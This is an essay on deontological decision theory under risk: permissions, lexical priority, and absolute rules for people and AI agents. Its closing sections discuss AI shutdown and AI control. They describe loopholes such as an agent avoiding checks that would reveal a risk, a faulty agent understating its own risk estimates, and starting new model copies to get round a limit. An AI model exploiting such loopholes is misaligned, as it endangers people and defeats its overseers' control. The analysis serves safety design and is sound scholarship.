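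Portmore can reasonably choose the first response. His theory then lets me take the manna or leave it, as Lazar's does. Portmore and Lazar disagree only about why I may take it, and it is not absurd to say that I have no moral reason to enrich myself.

Self-defence is a harder case for Portmore. If an innocent woman is about to be murdered, a bystander has a strong moral reason to save her by killing the attacker. It would be odd if that reason disappeared when she killed him herself, so that killing him became a morally worse act that she may perform because the alternative is too great a sacrifice. Portmore could posit a separate moral reason for her to kill the attacker, but then she might be required to defend herself, and Lazar thinks she may let herself be killed.

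Lazar's clause (ii) has a similar problem with equality. Suppose an equal division of the manna is morally best, but I want to take less so that everyone else can have a little more. The equal division is better for me, but it is also better because it is equal. Lazar replies that the inequality depends entirely on my well-being, so it should be up to me whether to bring it about. This reply works if I only refuse part of my share. But in his example the inequality also depends on what the others receive, so his reply needs a further argument.

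### Intransitive choices and reasonable costs

Orthodox decision theory requires preferences to be transitive, so if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C. An example from Frances Kamm, which Lazar cites, shows that permissions are not transitive. You may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may break an appointment to save the child, but you may not break the appointment to play golf.

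Lazar and Graham reply that COST permits intransitive preferences but doesn't require them. People can be consistent by, for instance, always doing what is expectedly best. This reply is adequate for a single choice. If golf, the rescue and the appointment are all available, COST forbids golf, because keeping the appointment is better and requires little sacrifice, but it permits the other two acts.

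A series of choices is more troublesome. A man could break his appointment to attempt the rescue, reach the water too late to keep the appointment, and then decide to play golf instead. Each choice may be permissible when he makes it, but together they let him skip the appointment for a game of golf.

COST also leaves open what counts as a reasonable cost. Lazar and Graham answer that this question is as fundamental as what makes one act morally better than another. That is fair, since no decision rule can settle every moral question. But Lazar's own trolley cases show how much depends on the answer. Diverting a trolley onto two strangers to save ten costs you nothing personally, so COST permits it only if saving the ten is morally at least as important as not killing the two. Letting your son die to save the ten must then achieve at least as much morally as letting him die to avoid killing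 the two. You lose your son either way, yet under COST the loss has to be unreasonable when it would save the ten and reasonable when it would avoid killing the two.

So the limit cannot depend only on the size of the moral gain. Deontologists can accept this, and Lazar and Graham think that people must sacrifice more to avoid harming others than to help them. But COST then relies on the word "reasonable" to draw much of the distinction between justifying and requiring that it was supposed to explain. COST also does not determine how much you must sacrifice to avoid an act that might be a killing or might merely be a failure to help.

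We must also choose which alternatives to compare an act's costs with. Suppose you could enter another burning building and save five people at the cost of moderate burns, or save ten at the cost of the same burns and a few light bruises. You may stay outside to avoid the burns, so neither rescue is required. But if you compare each act with every alternative, it is wrong to save only five, because saving the other five would add only the bruises. You may then save all ten or nobody. This gives someone unwilling to suffer the extra bruises a reason to save nobody, which is a strange result.

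If you instead compare each rescue with doing nothing, saving five is permissible because both rescues cost more than morality can demand. But then you may leave five people to die to avoid light bruises. *Accommodating Options* suggests that common opinion probably favours this second method, and offers a version of COST for each. Portmore's rule allows only comparisons among the alternatives, which Lazar counts against it. Having both versions is useful, but it means that COST does not settle the case.

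### Permission to leave the trolley alone

Lazar and Graham discuss a kind of permission that COST cannot explain. In the standard trolley case, you can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Many deontologists think that you may divert it, because one death is the lesser evil, but that you don't have to. COST implies that you must, because diverting the trolley is better, it costs you nothing, and its advantage is not a benefit to you.

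One could say that becoming a killer is itself a heavy personal burden. Lazar and Graham answer that the judgement that diverting the trolley is better already takes into account the special importance of what you do yourself. If the burden is psychological, they can suppose that your memory will be wiped immediately afterwards. If you merely have a strong preference not to divert the trolley, someone could compensate you enough to make up for it, and you would then have to kill the one person. But the compensation seems irrelevant to whether you must kill him.

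Perhaps killing one and letting five die are instead too close to rank. To test this, Lazar and Graham add a second side track with two people on it. One lever will kill one person and save five, the other will kill two and save five, and you do not know which is which. On this view, doing nothing is roughly as good as killing one but better than killing two. A gamble between the two tracks is therefore worse than doing nothing, and you may not pull either lever unless the chance of killing two is small. Lazar and Graham think you may take a greater risk than that, and surely an even greater one if the better lever would save twenty people. The view cannot easily allow for the extra lives, because the better lever must still count as no better than doing nothing.

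Their own explanation is that requiring someone to do harm is harder to justify than permitting it. Requiring you to kill the person on the side track would more strongly endorse using his life for other people's benefit than permitting you to kill him would. They therefore add a clause to COST, under which an act can also be permissible if the better alternatives impose unreasonable extra expected costs on other people. This clause permits you to leave the trolley alone. But they doubt that philosophers can keep adding a clause for every new kind of permission.

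A more general rule, which Lazar calls RJ, uses the two kinds of strength directly. It first discounts each reason by its probability. An act is then permissible if there are no requiring reasons against it, or if the reasons in its favour, both justifying and requiring, outweigh the requiring reasons against it. The numbers below, again only illustrative, show how RJ applies to the three trolley cases.

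| Act | Requiring reasons against | All reasons in favour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill two strangers to save ten | 8 | 10 | Permissible |
| Let the ten die to avoid killing the two | 4 | 8 | Permissible |
| Save your son instead of the ten | 4 | 6 | Permissible |
| Kill two strangers to save your son | 8 | 6 | Wrong |

The reason to save the ten has a total strength of 10, but only 4 of that can make it wrong to let them die. RJ can therefore yield all three of Lazar's verdicts and also permit leaving the trolley alone. It also applies directly to uncertain cases. If there is only a 0.3 chance that the two strangers are on the side track, the reason not to divert the trolley falls from 8 to 2.4. This is less than the 4 against letting the ten die, so diverting the trolley is required.

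RJ's numbers fit because someone can choose them to fit, and RJ does not explain why saving the ten should have a requiring strength of 4. COST at least traces many permissions to what the agent would lose by acting. Lazar and Graham acknowledge this disadvantage of more abstract rules and suggest that their extended version of COST may be more illuminating even if it gets some cases wrong.

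## Absolute rules under risk, for people and for AI agents

Absolutists cannot answer Jackson and Smith's objection by using finite weights, but Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach think expected utility theory can accommodate absolute rules.

An absolute rule is an example of lexical priority, a ranking in which one kind of consideration always takes priority over another, however much of the second is at stake. Many people who would not call themselves absolutists accept some ranking like this, such as thinking that you should save one life rather than cure any number of mild headaches.

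### Huemer's objection to lexical priority

Huemer argues that all such rankings, including rankings of good things, face the problem of the two skiers. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away. A charity would use any part of it to improve the lives of poor people. Two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and either might produce a masterpiece.

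Suppose that producing a masterpiece takes priority over helping the poor once the chance of success reaches 10 per cent, and that two artists each have a 9 per cent chance. Considered separately, each gift to an artist is a mistake, because the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so you ought to support both.

Huemer therefore prefers finite weights, and he sees no evidence that favours an absolute view over a moderate one.

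### Two separate scores

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) defends lexical priority by giving each act two scores. The agent compares acts by their expected score on the more important consideration and uses the other score only to break ties. His example is an official deciding whether to raise a speed limit, where passengers would enjoy the faster ride but public safety has priority.

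| Choice | Chance that the public is careless | Safety score if so | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.001 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Keep the limit | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 |

The official must keep the limit, however many passengers would enjoy the change, because keeping it is safer by a tenth of a point. To avoid this result, Lee-Stronach has the official ignore any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative, for example by odds of more than 99 to 1. The official then ignores the 0.001 chance of carelessness, so raising the limit scores 0 for safety and is allowed.

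This is an odd way to reach that verdict. The passengers' enjoyment plays no part in it, and raising the limit, which was expected to be slightly worse for safety, now counts as safer only because the official has left out the worst case.

Lee-Stronach's justification is that people with limited time and attention do better overall if they ignore remote possibilities. How remote these must be depends partly on the stakes. Ignoring them is sensible for an official who can't investigate every conspiracy theory. But he concedes that this justification would not apply to more capable agents who could take very small probabilities into account, which might include some AI agents.

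In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith also uses more than one score, but he would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. This may suit someone driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, but anyone responsible for millions of such drives has to plan for abnormal crashes.

### A ceiling on lesser goods

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory. They cap the total value of the lesser goods. For example, each additional headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a limit it never reaches.

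In an example from Lee-Stronach's thesis, you can spend $1,000 on mosquito nets that will save one life, or on aspirin that will cure 10,000 headaches. Saving the life has a value of 10, and the value of curing headaches approaches 10 as their number grows. If the nets are certain to work, you should buy them, however many headaches the aspirin would cure. But if there is a 99 per cent chance that the nets are defective, their expected value is only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while the aspirin's is about 5. You should then buy the aspirin, and reaching this verdict doesn't require ignoring any possibility.

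With these numbers, though, the life loses its priority if there is any doubt about saving it. A 90 per cent chance of saving it is worth 9, and enough headaches are worth 9.5. Huemer called this kind of rule impotent and pointless. To protect people from mere risks, the ceiling has to be lower. In Barrington's example, a breach of duty counts for −10 million and lesser goods can never total more than 1,000. No amount of lesser good can then justify a risk of more than 1 in 10,000, so choosing a ceiling amounts to choosing a risk threshold.

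This threshold is better than the simple kind. A risk of 1 in 20,000 counts for −500, so justifying it takes half the maximum value that lesser goods can have. As the risk approaches 1 in 10,000, the quantity of goods needed grows without limit. This avoids the sudden change that made 27 and 28 per cent so hard to tell apart in Tarsney's example, but someone still has to explain why the ceiling is 1,000.

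The main drawback is that people's interests count unequally. Smith gives a version in which the first person's headache counts for 1, the second's for a half and the third's for a quarter, while a death counts for 2. The eleventh person's headache then counts for less than a thousandth of the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

Barrington finds a worse problem when there are several ranks of duty. Suppose that saving lives takes priority over ordinary goods but ranks below not killing, so its value needs its own ceiling. Gary runs a charity that will save five million lives if he turns up for work today. One of his cars removes so much carbon from the air that driving it would save one more life, at an extra cost of one dollar. The value of the lives saved is already so close to the ceiling that another life adds almost nothing, so the dollar outweighs it, even though lexical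 priority was supposed to prevent such trades.

You also have to decide which goods count towards the ceiling. Suppose you bought the aspirin because the nets were probably defective, and you now receive another $1,000. If the headaches you already cured count, curing more is worth only about 0.001, so you should buy the nets. If the count starts again, curing more headaches is worth about 5, so you should buy aspirin again.

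Lee-Stronach shows that neither policy works in general. If the count restarts with every choice, giving $1,000 in monthly instalments does more good than giving it all at once, even if it cures the same headaches. If the count never restarts, the value of curing a headache today may depend on how many headaches people have cured throughout history. He tentatively suggests continuing the count for as long as the same person still needs the nets, because that person can complain of being passed over repeatedly. This seems fair to the person at risk of malaria, but it requires a record of whom you have passed over and when.

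### Lives against headaches

Many deontologists would explain the priority of lives differently, by saying that headaches should not count at all when someone's life is at stake. This is a form of limited aggregation, which lets you add up small harms when they compete with similar harms, but not when they compete with a much greater one. Lazar admits in *Duty and Doubt* that it is "extremely difficult" to extend this idea to risky choices.

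Suppose a patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying unless you treat him, and you could cure ten million headaches instead. The headaches count only if he would survive without treatment, because then no life is at stake. There is a 10 per cent chance of that. If a headache weighs 1 and a life weighs a million, the headaches have an expected weight of 0.1 × 10 million = 1 million, and the patient's life has an expected weight of 0.9 × 1 million = 900,000. You should therefore cure the headaches, although no number of them would outweigh his life if he were certain to die without treatment.

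Lazar thinks a more unusual theory of how reasons combine, or a more complicated principle, could prevent enough headaches from outweighing a life. The other option is to accept that they can. Anyone who accepts finite constraints has less reason to resist that conclusion, but many moderate deontologists would still find it hard to believe.

### Barrington's absolutist AI

Lazar also has a practical reason for wanting a deontological decision theory. Engineers already use probability theory and decision theory to build artificial agents that make important decisions. Without a deontological alternative, he warns, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists". He adds that a criterion too demanding for people to apply might suit a machine, which can process more information within a narrow field and does not panic.

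The warning assumes that AI agents will follow whatever decision theory is available. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argued that AI agents don't have to maximise expected value, and that developers should train them to obey absolute prohibitions. His argument doesn't require absolutism to be true.

Suppose the designers of an AI system think there is a one in a million chance that they would ever want it to kill millions of innocent people, and a one in a thousand chance that its goals are faulty in a way that would lead it to do so. If the system tries to kill them, a fault is about a thousand times more likely than a good reason. A very heavy but finite weight against killing would not stop a faulty system that wildly overestimated the good it could do. This is a better argument for an absolute rule than any Huemer considers.

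Barrington thinks prohibitions would also make it easier to switch AI systems off. Earlier proposals tried to make a system indifferent to whether anyone pressed its shutdown button, which requires a very delicate balance. A system with a duty not to interfere with its shutdown could leave the button alone even if it preferred to keep running.

Under risk, Barrington's agent works out the expected breach of duty for each act and rounds it to the nearest multiple of n, where n depends on the context. It chooses the act with the smallest rounded breach and breaks ties by expected value. The table below sets n at 0.01 and counts each killing as a breach of 1.

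| Act | Expected breach | Rounded breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 risk of killing one person | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.006 risk of killing one person | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 0.003 risk of killing 1,000 people | 3 | 3 |

If a harmless alternative is available, the agent may take the first risk for a good enough reason, but may not take the other two, however much good they would do. The last row shows why Barrington rounds the expected breach instead of ignoring small probabilities. Ignoring them would treat a 0.003 risk of killing a thousand people like a 0.003 risk of killing one. Risks that round to zero still matter a little, because the chance of a death also lowers an act's expected value. But there is still a sudden change at half of n, where a risk of 0.0049 rounds to zero and a risk of 0.0051 does not, so the old complaint that thresholds are arbitrary applies again.

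Another of Barrington's cases shows a stranger consequence. Ronnie is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. If any other chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. We assume that a 0.01 risk of killing her rounds to zero.

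If Ronnie knew the loaded chamber was in line, he would have to refrain, since he must not kill. If he knew it was not, he should also refrain, because there would be no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, so he ought to pull the trigger. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact holds, you ought to do it. Barrington replies that an absolutist can explain the violation, because the risk is low enough to be permitted and there are still lives to save.

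That explanation is reasonable, but the case is worrying for AI safety. If Ronnie could check the revolver first, he would never fire, and the others would die if the chamber was loaded. He does better by his own rule if he doesn't check. An AI agent with a rounded rule could likewise have a reason to avoid finding out whether its act would kill someone.

Barrington suggests two ways to train such agents. One is to penalise them for taking an excessive risk even when it turns out well. A system that prescribes a headache pill with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient would lose reward even if the pill cured the headache. The other is to train one component to pursue the goal and a second to veto acts that are too risky. The second design seems safer if the vetoing component makes its own risk estimates, because a faulty agent that estimates its own risks might put the risk of a dangerous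 act at 0.004 and go ahead.

### Small risks over many acts

If two separate acts each carry a 0.003 risk of killing someone, both risks round to zero, although together the acts have the same expected breach as the forbidden 0.006 risk. Barrington's remedy is to round more finely once the agent has taken a risk. For example, if n falls to 0.005 after the first act, the second act's risk rounds to 0.005 and the act is no longer permitted.

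This remedy becomes very restrictive for an agent that acts often. Suppose an AI agent performs 10,000 independent acts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one killing is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. If the agent rounds its running total to the nearest 0.01, the total rounds to zero for the first 50 acts, and the agent must then refuse every further act of this kind, however useful. A limit of 5 per cent on the total probability of killing anyone would allow 512 acts.

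Designers would also have to decide whose acts to count, a question Huemer raised about jurors. Many copies of one AI model can run at once. If each copy keeps its own count, a company can get around the limit by starting new copies. If they all share a count, the risks one copy takes may later prevent another from doing anything useful.

It is also unclear how much past harm should matter. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) imagines a killer who will murder his captives unless you agree to flip a coin. If it lands heads, they go free, but if it lands tails, he kills somebody else and you face the same choice again. If you keep flipping until you get heads, the expected number of deaths is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is one. Lazar sets the number of captives so that saving them is worth exactly one death.

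Now suppose the first flip lands tails. One person is dead, but you face the same choice as before, so a simple expected value approach lets you flip again. It would still let you flip after ten tails in a row and ten deaths. Under a fixed limit of one death, you would have to stop after the first tails and let the captives die. Lazar thinks this is "surely too severe", but he also thinks that the harm you have already done should sometimes affect what you may do next. That seems right, though the designer of an AI agent would still have to decide how quickly to tighten its limits.

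The designer's choice is simpler in one respect, because the agent chooses 10,000 times but the designer decides only once whether to release it. That single decision carries the whole 63 per cent risk. To keep the total below 5 per cent, the designer would need to reduce the risk of each act to about 1 in 195,000. Lazar has argued that whether to judge acts singly or as a campaign can depend on whether each is a necessary part of a series that is justified as a whole. An AI agent's acts might form such a series if people could not get the benefits without the individual risks.

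The rules differ in what the designer has to decide and in how they treat these 10,000 acts:

| Rule | What the designer must choose | Verdict on the 10,000 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each act | The highest permitted risk | Permits them all if the limit is above 1 in 10,000 |
| Rounded rule with a running total | The size of n, and whose past acts count | Stops the agent after about 50 if n is 0.01 |
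| Finite weight | How much good would justify a killing | Permits each act that does enough good |

If a killing weighs as much as saving 200 lives, each act must do at least a fiftieth as much good as saving a life. That would rule out most errands but not most emergency medicine. A finite weight therefore leads to the most sensible verdicts if the agent's estimates are reliable. If the estimates are unreliable, Barrington's argument for a firm prohibition is stronger, at least for acts such as mass killing that designers would almost never want an agent to commit.

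### An agent without interests

Permissions to do less than the best raise a separate problem for AI, because under COST they depend on what the agent itself stands to lose or gain. If an AI agent has no interests of its own, it seems to follow that it has no such permissions and must always choose the expectedly best act that constraints allow.

Suppose you ask an AI agent to buy you the last ticket to a play, and it knows that a stranger would enjoy the play slightly more. You would be permitted to buy the ticket yourself, but under COST the agent would have to leave it for the stranger, because your disappointment is not a cost to the agent. To avoid this problem, a designer who wanted to use COST would need the extended version, in which Lazar and Graham added a clause about unreasonable costs to other people, including you.
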